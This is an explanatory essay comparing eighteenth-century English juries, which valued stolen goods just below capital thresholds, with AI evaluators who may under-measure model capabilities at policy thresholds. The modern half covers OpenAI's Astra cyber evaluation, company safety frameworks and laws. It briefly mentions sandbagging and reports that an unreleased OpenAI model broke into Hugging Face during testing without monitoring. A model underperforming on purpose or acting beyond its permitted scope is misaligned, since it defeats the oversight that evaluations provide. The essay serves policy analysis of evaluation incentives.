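# Jury undervaluation of stolen goods and the under-measurement of AI capabilities at automatic thresholds

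## Fixed thresholds, automatic consequences and the people who measure

In eighteenth-century England, many thefts carried the death penalty if the goods were worth more than a fixed amount or exactly that amount, and juries often spared the thief by valuing the goods slightly below it. The jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". In September 1732, a London jury tried Elizabeth Hobbs for stealing money from a dwelling house, which was punishable by death if the sum was 40 shillings or more. Hobbs had confessed. The money included two guineas, two half-guineas and 44 shillings in other coin, more than five pounds in total, but the jury valued it at 39 shillings.

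In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, measured how well an unreleased model named Astra could break into computer systems. Under a rule OpenAI had set beforehand, a model that reached a level of ability called "Critical" would need strong safeguards during development as well as before release. In one of the tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model attacked a well-protected web browser, found previously unknown flaws and combined them to run commands on the host machine. On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical.

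The jury and OpenAI both knew what would follow from their findings, but the jury valued the goods below the threshold, while OpenAI rated its model's capabilities above one. Would people who test AI models behave more like the jury if crossing a threshold automatically brought a heavy restriction, such as a ban on release? And what would deter them from under-measuring? No published study appears to test the comparison directly, so the argument rests on analogy.

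### What the two cases have in common

In each case, someone measures a quantity knowing what consequence will follow if it reaches a cut-off. In AI policy the cut-off is usually a *capability threshold*, a level of measured AI ability at which a rule or company policy requires some action. The measurer is the *evaluator*, whoever tests the model and reports the result, who may be the developer's own staff, a contractor or a public body.

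An *automatic consequence* must follow once a threshold has been crossed, with no further decision by anyone. A *graded consequence* grows with the measurement, smoothly or in steps, without a single large jump. For example, a hypothetical rule might delay a model's release by 100 days if the model scores at least 50 on some test. An evaluator who reports 49 when the best estimate is 50 saves the developer 100 days. If the rule instead adds two days for every point scored, the same error saves two days. The developer therefore gains fifty times as much from the error under the first rule.

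Hobbs's jury could not honestly have arrived at 39 shillings, because everyone knew what a guinea was worth. Most measurements allow more discretion. Two people can value a used coat differently in good faith, and an AI evaluator can choose which tests to run, for how long and with what tools. *Measurement latitude* is the set of choices in a measurement that can change the result without any false statement. When latitude is wide, an evaluator can under-report (give a figure below their own best estimate) without telling a lie that anyone could later prove.

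If many measurers shade their results in the same direction, the values cluster just on one side of the cut-off and leave a gap on the other. Economists call this *bunching*. A long run of verdicts at 39 shillings with hardly any at 40 or 41 would be a clear case. But bunching is visible only in large collections of comparable numbers. AI developers publish a handful of threshold findings a year, based on different tests and often given as a judgement without a single score. Evaluators could therefore be shading results quite heavily without producing visible bunching.

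### How evaluators test for dangerous capabilities

Developers start with a harm they fear, such as an attacker using their model to break into a hospital's network. Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so evaluators build tasks that stand in for parts of it. They give the model the tools it would need, let it attempt the tasks, and score the attempts. Developers mostly write their thresholds in words rather than numbers, so someone then has to argue whether the scores show that the model has reached the threshold.

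OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how much judgement goes into that last step. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks in which a model must turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material about those flaws had leaked into the training data, so its staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did well on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. One branch of the Critical threshold concerns attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". A reluctant evaluator could truthfully have written that one browser and one operating system are not many, but OpenAI read the evidence the other way.

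*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, including through better prompts, extra tools, additional training and repeated attempts. Repetition alone can greatly change the result. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in twenty therefore has a 5 percent chance of success with one attempt, 40 percent with ten and 92 percent with fifty. An evaluator who allows one attempt and another who allows fifty can both report accurate results but give readers opposite impressions of the same model.

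The choice of configuration matters as much. OpenAI's published Astra results came from a version with access through Daybreak Blue, a programme that lets approved defenders use more of the model's cybersecurity skills. The default version refuses many such requests, so testing it would have measured refusals as well as skill and probably produced lower scores. Testing either version is reasonable, but only the more permissive one comes close to showing what the model can do.

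*Under-elicitation* is testing that shows less than a model can do because too little work went into drawing out its abilities, whether on purpose or by accident. Accidental cases are common enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nothing in that account suggests a motive to aim low, which is a reason not to assume one behind every low estimate. A low score can also come from *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance by the model itself.

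It is also easier to show that a model can carry out an attack than that it can't, because a single success is enough to show that it can. If an evaluator runs a task *n* times and sees no success, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 100 failures that limit is 3 percent, and an attacker with a 3 percent success rate would expect about thirty successes in a thousand attempts. The limit applies only to the prompts and tools the evaluator used, and better ones may be found soon afterwards.

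Careful evaluators therefore tend to use double negatives. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in early August, before the further tests, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A rule can place the burden of proof on either side. If restrictions apply only once someone demonstrates the dangerous ability, weak elicitation keeps a model under the threshold. Weak elicitation helps the developer less if restrictions apply until someone makes a good case that the ability is absent, because an obviously thin test makes a poor case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took the second approach in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that its models were far enough from its thresholds.

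### How automatic the rules are in December 2026

No AI rule now in force works quite like the theft statutes. Where a rule concerns a model's capabilities, the company tests its own model and decides what to do about the result. The most nearly automatic rule triggers legal duties based on the amount of computation used in training.

| Rule | Who measures | What follows above the line | Who can waive or rewrite it | Penalty for a false report |
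|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Anthropic | A published risk analysis; outside review in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board approves changes | None of its own; SB 53 applies |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI | Safeguards before release (High) and also during development (Critical) | OpenAI's leadership, with a board committee overseeing | None of its own; SB 53 applies |
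| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Google DeepMind | Additional safeguards | Google | None of its own; SB 53 applies |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Duty to publish a safety framework and follow it | Developer can rewrite its framework, with published reasons | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
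| EU AI Act, training-compute presumption | Developer | Extra legal duties | European Commission can accept a rebuttal or change the figure | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Anthropic started with something close to an automatic consequence and has moved away from it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. A year later, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". Reaching it now led to more testing instead of automatically raising the required safety standard. The same revision replaced two fixed numbers, an amount of elicitation equal to 1 percent of compute and a sixfold safety buffer, with general requirements, including that evaluators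 match the effort a real adversary would make. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. Those are fair reasons, but the change also gave evaluators more latitude.

The larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists capability thresholds beside two sets of measures. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on December 2. Anthropic plans to carry out one set of measures whatever its rivals do. It recommends the other set to the whole industry but declines to commit to it unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

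One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, to at least double the normal rate, that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. In the policy's worked example, computing power and better algorithms together give a ninefold gain in a normal year, so doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A small disagreement about the normal gain therefore changes the threshold considerably. An evaluator who put the normal gain at tenfold would look for a 100-fold gain in a year. In July Anthropic also settled a disputed case, saying it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

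If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this line, two firm commitments can apply. Anthropic must obtain outside review of its risk report if the public version leaves out important information. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must also delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Both commitments depend on Anthropic's own finding that the model crossed the threshold, so neither applies if Anthropic finds that the model falls just short. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment and on any release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already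 pose.

OpenAI's rule is firmer on paper. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, once OpenAI finds that a model has reached the "High" level, it must not deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", it must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. Whether the safeguards are sufficient is a separate judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the April 2025 version, points out that OpenAI gave no details of the capability tests in the document and had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds.

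OpenAI first applied the upper level to Astra, and the result was a condition on release. OpenAI published its Critical finding on September 1 and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on September 3 with stronger protections. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Constantin put the additional computation for new monitoring at roughly 20 percent. Some of the delay and added computation resulted from the Hugging Face break-in rather than the Critical finding. Even so, a developer that expects to release a model within days of an adverse finding has much less reason to avoid the finding than a juror had to avoid a hanging.

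OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, though its September documents on Astra still applied the existing one. In the same month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November the company brought in outside assessors, including the research organisations METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects of the assessments as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

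**Google DeepMind.** *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's, in version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), depends on whether the model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind's evaluators therefore have to estimate expected harm, and the same ability could count as High at OpenAI but fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's staff judge whether a model has reached the threshold, and Google decides whether the safeguards suffice.

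Estimating expected harm takes a great deal of judgement. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For the world's baseline damage from cybercrime they use about $500 billion a year, from an estimate whose 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because the terms are multiplied, an evaluator who sets each of the three 10 percent low ends up 27 percent low overall, and each choice could look reasonable by itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list an incentive for "artificially low risk estimates" among the arguments against thresholds of this kind. They recommend that such thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

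Outsiders can check little of this at any of the companies. Anterola and colleagues note that developers often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and they grade written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

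California and New York have begun to attach penalties to these private policies, while leaving the measurement to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material changes. The state does not set the capability thresholds, so developers can still change their own.

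SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the full rules cover. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an evaluator could be penalized for inventing a score but probably not for running a minimal test and describing it accurately. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework.

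New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes the same approach, with a penalty of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature first passed a bill that would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it dropped that ban in its agreement with the governor. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but neither ties a restriction to a test score.

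The European Union comes closest to an automatic trigger by measuring training computation, which is simpler to measure than capabilities. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Companies can estimate training computation from their own records. A common approximation multiplies six by the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 9 × 10^24 with 100 billion parameters, just under the threshold, and 1.08 × 10^25 with 120 billion, just over it.

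Developers still have some discretion in measuring training computation, such as over which preparatory runs to count, but far less than in a test of hacking skill. A developer could also avoid the presumption openly by training a slightly smaller model. Its report would still be accurate because it would have used less computation, whereas no jury could change the actual value of Hobbs's coins. The rule's weakness is its choice of measure. Koessler and colleagues call training computation a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter.

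A developer can also challenge the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also amend the figure of 10^25. Unlike under the company policies, someone other than the developer makes the final decision. A developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request from the Commission can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

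Several proposals would go further, including the principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The bluntest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 and which has not become law. As the magazine *Reason* described it in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system that shows at least one of a list of "precursor" traits, and would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A developer can waive or rewrite its own policy, but only Congress could waive or rewrite such a statute. An evaluator who lied to the new department would risk prosecution, because knowingly false statements to a federal department are already a crime under general US law. But someone would still have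 to decide whether a given system had a precursor trait, using tests with all the latitude described above, and would know that finding one made the system illegal.

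## How English juries undervalued stolen goods

For more than a century, English jurors had to make similar findings under theft laws that Parliament had tightened one act at a time.

### The law of theft by value

English law had long divided theft into two grades, which Blackstone described in book 4, chapter 17 of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, first published in the 1760s. Stealing goods worth more than twelve pence was grand larceny, which in principle carried the death penalty. Stealing goods worth twelve pence or less was petty larceny, which usually led to a whipping. (There were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound, and a guinea was a gold coin worth 21 shillings.)

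In practice few people were hanged for plain grand larceny, because most could claim *benefit of clergy*. This began in the Middle Ages as the right of clergymen to escape the king's courts. Judges and Parliament gradually extended it to laymen, and by the early eighteenth century anyone convicted of ordinary grand larceny could claim it for a first offence. The convict was branded on the hand and could also be imprisoned for up to a year. After 1718 courts could instead transport convicts to the American colonies, usually for seven years.

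Parliament made particular kinds of theft capital again by removing benefit of clergy from them. An act of 1699 did this for stealing goods worth five shillings "privately", meaning unnoticed, from a shop, warehouse, coach-house or stable. An act of 1713 covered anyone who stole money or goods "of the value of forty shillings or more, in any dwelling house", as worded in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. An act of 1751 set the same figure for theft from vessels on navigable rivers and from wharves. Picking pockets, defined as privately stealing more than twelve pence from someone's person, had been capital since 1565.

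| Kind of theft | Capital if the value was | Figure that juries found instead |
|---|---|---|
| Privately from the person | More than 12 pence | 10 pence |
| Privately from a shop, warehouse, coach-house or stable | 5 shillings or more | 4 shillings and 10 pence |
| From a dwelling-house | 40 shillings or more | 39 shillings |
| From a river vessel or a wharf | 40 shillings or more | 39 shillings |

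When a jury convicted on the full charge, the judge had to pronounce a death sentence, but the Crown could pardon the convict afterwards, and by 1800 it usually did.

### Verdicts at 39 shillings

At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, the jury decided the offence and the judge alone decided the sentence. The indictment listed the stolen goods, put a value on them and described the place of the theft. The jury could convict on the whole charge, acquit, or return a partial verdict, which convicted the prisoner of theft but not of the capital offence. The judge then sentenced for the lesser crime. The economist Randi Hjalmarsson, in *Episode 31* (2020) of the podcast *Probable Causation*, puts the average trial in the early 1800s at about eight minutes. One jury heard case after case and, for at least part of the period, huddled in the courtroom to agree on a verdict after each one.

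In July 1801, David Jacobs was tried for stealing eight pieces of silk ribbon, 288 yards in all, from premises in Wood Street, Cheapside. The indictment valued the ribbon at £4, twice the amount at which theft from a house became punishable by death. According to the Old Bailey Proceedings, the published reports of the court's trials, the jury convicted him of a lesser offence and the court sent him to Newgate prison.

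The best-known collection of low valuations comes from Thomas Fowell Buxton, a member of Parliament who campaigned against hanging people for property crimes. According to Hansard, in May 1821 he read out 25 Old Bailey indictments to the House of Commons, with the value charged and the value found in each. In fifteen of them, the jury found a value of 39 shillings. Mary Whiting had taken seven guineas and 34 shillings in coin, and William Fox had taken £50 in money. Joseph Court had stolen gold beads, earrings, seals and bracelets from a barge on the Thames, and the values in his indictment add up to about £303, more than 150 times what the jury found. Buxton picked these cases to win an argument, so they can't be used to work out how often juries undervalued goods. He said that he had 1,200 more like them in his hand and that anyone who looked could find 12,000.

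The pattern is hard to explain innocently in the case of William Earl, who faced three indictments for stealing lace. The jury valued 13¾ yards taken from one house at 39 shillings, and 4½ yards taken from another house at the same amount. It valued 13½ yards taken from a shop, where the capital figure was five shillings, at 4 shillings and 10 pence. These valuations put the lace at roughly 2 shillings and 10 pence, 8 shillings and 8 pence, and 4 pence a yard, respectively. Lace varies in quality, but that is unlikely to explain why each total fell just below the capital threshold.

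Jurors evidently did not try to produce believable figures. They returned the same few numbers whatever the goods were, so "39 shillings" was less an estimate than a label for "guilty, but not to hang". They could be this open because judges had been unable to punish jurors for a verdict since Bushell's Case in 1670. James Abercromby, a supporter of reform, told the Commons in 1811 that what jurors did every session "could go by no other name than that of perjury", but accepted that no court could punish them for it.

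Some of Buxton's examples support his argument less well than he supposed. In four of the cases where the jury valued the goods at ten pence, the thieves had taken poultry, geese, pigs or soap, and the charge as he read it mentions no house, shop or pocket. A first offender would not normally have hanged for these thefts, since benefit of clergy still applied. If Buxton gave the charges in full, juries were also undervaluing goods to reduce grand larceny to petty larceny when much less than a life was at stake.

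### Blackstone and the falling value of money

Blackstone traced the twelve-penny line back some 800 years to King Athelstan. The line had not changed since then, but money had lost most of its value, so the law had grown harsher without anyone deciding that it should. He wrote that the mercy of juries would often make them "strain a point" and value goods at under twelve pence when they were worth far more. He thought this "evidently justifiable and proper" so long as the jury was only converting modern money into the old standard. He called anything beyond that "a kind of pious perjury", and in his view the habit was an admission that the law was too severe.

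Inflation can excuse quite a lot of the undervaluation at the twelve-penny limit for petty larceny. Buxton quoted the seventeenth-century antiquary Henry Spelman, who reckoned that what had once cost twelve pence often cost 20 or even 40 shillings by his time, a rise of twenty to forty times. By that estimate, a jury could treat the theft of goods worth a pound as petty larceny with a fairly clear conscience.

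Inflation is a much weaker excuse for undervaluation under the eighteenth-century statutes, because their thresholds were recent. Elizabeth Hobbs's jury reduced 107 shillings to 39 only nineteen years after Parliament had set the threshold at 40. Prices would have had to rise to 2.7 times their earlier level in those years to justify the reduction. In 1807 an apprentice was tried for taking his master's pocket-book, which held six £10 notes, or 1,200 shillings. The jury valued the notes at 39 shillings. Inflation could justify that figure only if prices had risen about thirtyfold since 1713, and they had risen far less.

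Samuel Romilly, the lawyer who led the campaign to repeal these acts, knew Blackstone's argument and rejected it. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in 1818 that the practice had "a most immoral tendency" and that Parliament ought to remove the temptation. Judges elsewhere had accepted the practice. In *State v. Bennet* (South Carolina, 1815), Judge Nott considered whether a jury could find petty larceny when every witness had sworn to a higher value. He conceded that this might look absurd, but wrote that courts had indulged juries in their pious perjury "until it has become the law".

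### Victims, prosecutors and judges

Judges and victims helped jurors undervalue stolen goods. When Martha Walmsley was tried for taking clothes, shoes and curtains worth £3 10 shillings from a house, the court told the owner that valuing them under 40 shillings would save her life. "God forbid I should take her life!" he answered, and put the goods at eight shillings. The jury agreed, so its verdict matched the evidence before it, even though the judge had prompted the owner to give a false value.

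The value could also be lowered before trial. England had no public prosecutor for ordinary theft, so the victim normally had to bring the case and pay for it. A Commons committee on the criminal law heard in 1819 that the managers of a public institution whose building had been robbed refused to take part in a prosecution unless the goods were valued under 40 shillings, according to the *Monthly Repository*'s reprint of the committee's report. Prosecutors could instead leave the house or shop out of the indictment, so that a capital theft was tried as a plain one. William Frankland, who defended the existing laws, said in 1811 that this happened frequently, although a judge who noticed during the trial might throw out the indictment and order a new one.

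Other victims did not come to court. Abercromby's official figures for theft from dwelling-houses show that magistrates committed 669 people for trial from 1802 to 1806, but the courts tried only 379. He blamed the death penalty for the gap. Spencer Perceval, then prime minister and Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that trouble and expense also deterred victims, and the totals do not show how much each motive mattered. When the same objection came up ten years later, Buxton pointed out that jurors saved no money by being lenient, so expense could not explain their verdicts.

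Juries could also spare a prisoner from hanging by adjusting facts other than value. In shop cases the theft had to be private for the capital charge to hold. Buxton described jurors who reasoned that direct evidence meant someone had seen the theft, so it was not private, while circumstantial evidence was too weak to hang a man on. Other juries supposed that the prisoner had taken the property bit by bit on different days, never reaching the capital sum at any one time. Buxton mocked one such jury, saying it must have believed that a man stole a live pig in slices and put it back together before selling it. Juries also found prisoners guilty of stealing "but not in the dwelling-house", even where the thief had broken open a locked drawer inside it.

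### How common partial verdicts were

Members of Parliament put several sets of court returns before the Commons. Abercromby's, in Hansard's report of March 1811, cover theft from dwelling-houses over about ten years. Of 895 people tried, juries acquitted 155 (17 percent) and found 414 (46 percent) guilty of stealing less than 40 shillings' worth. Those 414 were more than half of the 740 people convicted.

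Romilly's returns for 1805 to 1817 show 655 people indicted for theft from shops. Juries convicted 113 on the capital charge and 365, or 56 percent, of simple larceny. None of the 113 was hanged. His figures for theft from dwelling-houses through 1816 show 1,228 people tried and one executed. Hansard prints 312 capital convictions, but Romilly's component figures add up to 342, which also agrees with his figure of 886 for the others tried.

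Some of these partial verdicts were true, because the goods were worth less than the indictment claimed or the shop theft was not private. Romilly said that either prosecutors had wrongly brought a capital charge against 365 people or juries had broken their oaths 365 times. Probably some of the charges were wrong and some of the verdicts were false, but court totals don't show how many of each. Cases involving coin and banknotes, like Hobbs's, are better evidence.

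Romilly had used similar figures in 1810, but Hansard's text of that speech is corrupt where he gives them. In it, he says that over seven years in London and Middlesex the executions were "as 8 to 1,802", and then that one person was executed out of 1,872. The phrase "8 to 1,802" is very likely a garbled version of the dates 1802 to 1808, which span seven years. He would then have meant that in those years magistrates committed 1,872 people for stealing in houses and shops, and that one of them was hanged. That total is roughly the right size, since Abercromby's 669 committals for houses over five years and the 598 that Romilly gave in 1811 for shops imply nearly 1,800 over seven. But Romilly also said in 1811 that there had been two executions for theft from houses in five years, so it is less certain that only one person was hanged than that executions were rare.

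Juries went on undervaluing goods long after most death sentences had stopped being carried out, which matters for the comparison with AI evaluators. Romilly told the Commons that at the start of George III's reign, in 1760, the Crown executed three convicts for every two it pardoned, whereas by 1811 it executed about one in seventeen. A juror who knew those later odds had much less reason to lie than a juror in Hobbs's day. Jurors may not have known the odds, or may have been unwilling to take even a small chance with someone's life. The sentencing was also terrible to watch. A member named Morris recalled a young woman who fell senseless as the judge, Lord Kenyon, began to pronounce the sentence, and Kenyon cried out that he did not mean to hang her. Valuing goods at 39 shillings may also have become a habit by then.

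### Witnesses who disagreed

Two judges who tried cases at the Old Bailey, the Recorder of London and the Common Serjeant, denied that there was much of a problem. In 1811 Frankland read the Commons their written answers on whether prosecutors were reluctant to prosecute, or jurors to convict, when the evidence was complete. The Recorder, in Hansard's report, knew of no reluctance among prosecutors and had never known "a jury loth to convict". The Common Serjeant had noticed some reluctance where the goods were worth very little, but otherwise found juries as ready to apply the law to these thieves as to any others.

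Their answers deserve some weight, since few people had watched more trials. But the question seems to have concerned picking pockets, which had stopped being capital in 1808, rather than thefts from houses and shops. It also contained a loophole, because a juror who wanted to spare a prisoner could decide that the evidence was incomplete. Both men also opposed repealing the acts on houses, shops and rivers. Frankland was on their side of the debate, yet he spoke of a "disposition in juries and witnesses, to shut their eyes" to the real value of stolen goods, even though admitting this made his case harder to argue.

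The 1819 committee heard the opposite from nearly everyone. Shelton had been clerk of arraigns at the Old Bailey, reading out the charges, for almost forty years. According to the committee's report, reprinted in the *Monthly Repository* in 1820, he said that juries were anxious to reduce the value of property wherever the death penalty depended on it. The solicitor Harmer, who had acted for some 2,000 prisoners, had often seen juries lower values "contrary to clear proof". He said that experienced thieves understood this well, and that some asked for a capital charge because it gave them a better chance of getting off.

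The government's Solicitor General complained in 1821 that opponents of the death penalty had pushed to testify before the committee while people who disagreed stayed away. Another member pointed out that the committee had not examined any serving judges. Buxton replied that the sceptics on the committee had sat through months of hearings without producing one witness. The complaint about selection is fair, but it applies only to the testimony. The case also rests on verdicts in which juries found that £50 in cash was worth 39 shillings.

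### What happened when the line moved

In 1820, Parliament abolished the death penalty for theft from shops under the 1699 act. In 1827, the Larceny Act, a general reform of the law of theft, abolished the distinction between grand and petty larceny and raised the value at which theft from a house was punishable by death from 40 shillings to £5. Parliament abolished the death penalty for theft from a house in 1832.

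Frankland had already offered in 1811 to raise the figure to as much as £40, hoping to cure juries and witnesses of their blindness about values, and the Recorder thought the amounts "might deserve some consideration". The increase to £5 in 1827 was a good test of whether jurors had been valuing goods honestly. Honest valuations would not have changed with the law, but if jurors had been aiming below the line, the cluster at 39 shillings should have thinned out after 1827 and a new one should have appeared just under £5.

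The evidence available here comes from one defendant, Frederick Byrne, who was tried in January 1829 for stealing a gold watch from a house he had entered by pretending to look for lodgings. The indictment valued the watch at £8, but *The Spectator* reported that the jury found him guilty of stealing "under 5*l.*" (£5). Two years earlier that verdict would not have spared him a capital conviction, because the threshold was lower and even a £4 watch would have exceeded it. The jury had plainly matched its valuation to the new threshold of £5. Byrne was then tried for stealing a second watch, valued at £10, and his counsel tried to persuade the jury that it was also worth less than £5. This time the jury convicted him on the full charge, and the court sentenced him to death.

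One merciful verdict and one refusal are too few to show a trend. The report also doesn't give an exact figure for the first watch, so we can't tell whether jurors had adopted a new conventional number to replace 39 shillings. A tally of the values juries found before and after 1827 would settle the matter, and the necessary trial reports are now online.

### What happened when the death penalty went

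If juries' verdicts were influenced by fear of sending thieves to hang, they should have changed once the death penalty was removed. Buxton gave Parliament some early evidence that they did. In about 1811, cloth bleachers in England and Ireland asked Parliament to stop hanging people who stole from bleaching-grounds, because thieves were escaping punishment, and Parliament agreed. Lancashire juries had acquitted at least a third of the accused while the offence was capital. In the last five years of Buxton's figures they acquitted nobody, though he counted only nine offences.

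The solicitor of excise told the 1819 committee about a revenue offence that carried a £500 fine until 1806, when Parliament made it punishable by transportation. Juries convicted 19 of 21 defendants in the twelve years before the change and 3 of 9 in the twelve years after. The numbers are tiny, but the case is interesting because neither punishment was death.

Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, put the question to a far larger body of trials. Parliament abolished the death penalty one offence at a time, which let them compare each offence with others whose punishment did not change in the same year. This is known as a difference-in-differences design. Suppose that convictions for one crime rose by 20 percentage points after abolition, while convictions for unaffected crimes rose by 5 over the same period. The method would credit abolition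 with the remaining 15. In simplified form, their model is:

guilty = β × (offence no longer capital) + offence effect + year effect + month effect + error

The offence effect allows for some crimes always being easier to prove than others, and the year and month effects allow for changes that touched every trial, such as the arrival of the police. What remains, β, is the estimated effect of abolition. Bindler and Hjalmarsson's main sample holds 104,910 Old Bailey cases across 25 offences from 1803 to 1871. These are their results once they allow for other characteristics of the cases:

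| Outcome | Change after abolition, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any offence | +7.6 | 3.7 |
| Guilty of the original charge | +15.9 | 3.2 |
| Guilty of a lesser offence, among those convicted | −15.3 | 4.6 |
| Jury recommended mercy, among those convicted | −6.0 | 2.0 |

The rise in convictions of any kind is the least certain of these results. It is statistically significant by the usual test, but not by a stricter one that accounts for the small number of offences compared (25). The shift from lesser charges to the original ones is significant by both tests.

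The average also combines very different effects for different kinds of crime. For violent and sexual offences, abolition raised the chance of any conviction by 37 percent, or 22 percentage points in the American Economic Association's published figures. For property crimes, that chance barely changed, but convictions on the original charge rose by 21 percent and convictions on lesser charges fell. Hjalmarsson's explanation is that a jury that wanted to spare a violent offender often had no choice but to acquit, whereas in a theft case it could usually convict on a lesser offence, because the law defined many thefts by the value of the goods.

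Bindler and Hjalmarsson looked for other explanations. Milder punishments might have encouraged victims to bring more cases, or different ones, but the number of cases did not jump at the time of the reforms. They also searched the trial reports for words such as "evidence", "witness" and "police" and found no sign that prosecutions had become stronger. Leaving out any one offence did not change the results, and the effects lasted for years.

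Their other experiment used the American Revolution, which abruptly stopped transportation to the colonies in 1776. For crimes that did not carry the death penalty, the expected punishment became milder, usually prison. Defendants had been about 8 percent less likely to be convicted while transportation was available. When transportation resumed, to Australia, convictions fell as the theory would predict, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The changes affected almost every offence at once, so there was no good comparison group, and the war may have altered verdicts in other ways. Still, like the excise figures, the result suggests that juries also responded to punishments well short of death.

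These estimates do not measure how far juries misstated values. The data record whether a jury convicted and on what charge, and the property crimes include burglary and animal theft, for which the death penalty did not depend on the value of the goods. A jury could spare a burglar by finding that he had stolen but had not broken in. The 15-point fall in lesser verdicts therefore covers every way juries used such verdicts to spare defendants, and the study does not separate out the share that came from valuing £5 or £50 worth of goods at 39 shillings.

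## The view that severe automatic penalties distort measurement

Romilly wanted to repeal the theft statutes mainly because he thought they protected thieves. In 1810, according to Hansard, he told the Commons that the failure to carry out these laws caused crime "by holding out a prospect of impunity". By the same reasoning, if a restriction on AI is so severe that evaluators avoid triggering it, a dangerous model may end up with no restriction.

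### Romilly's argument

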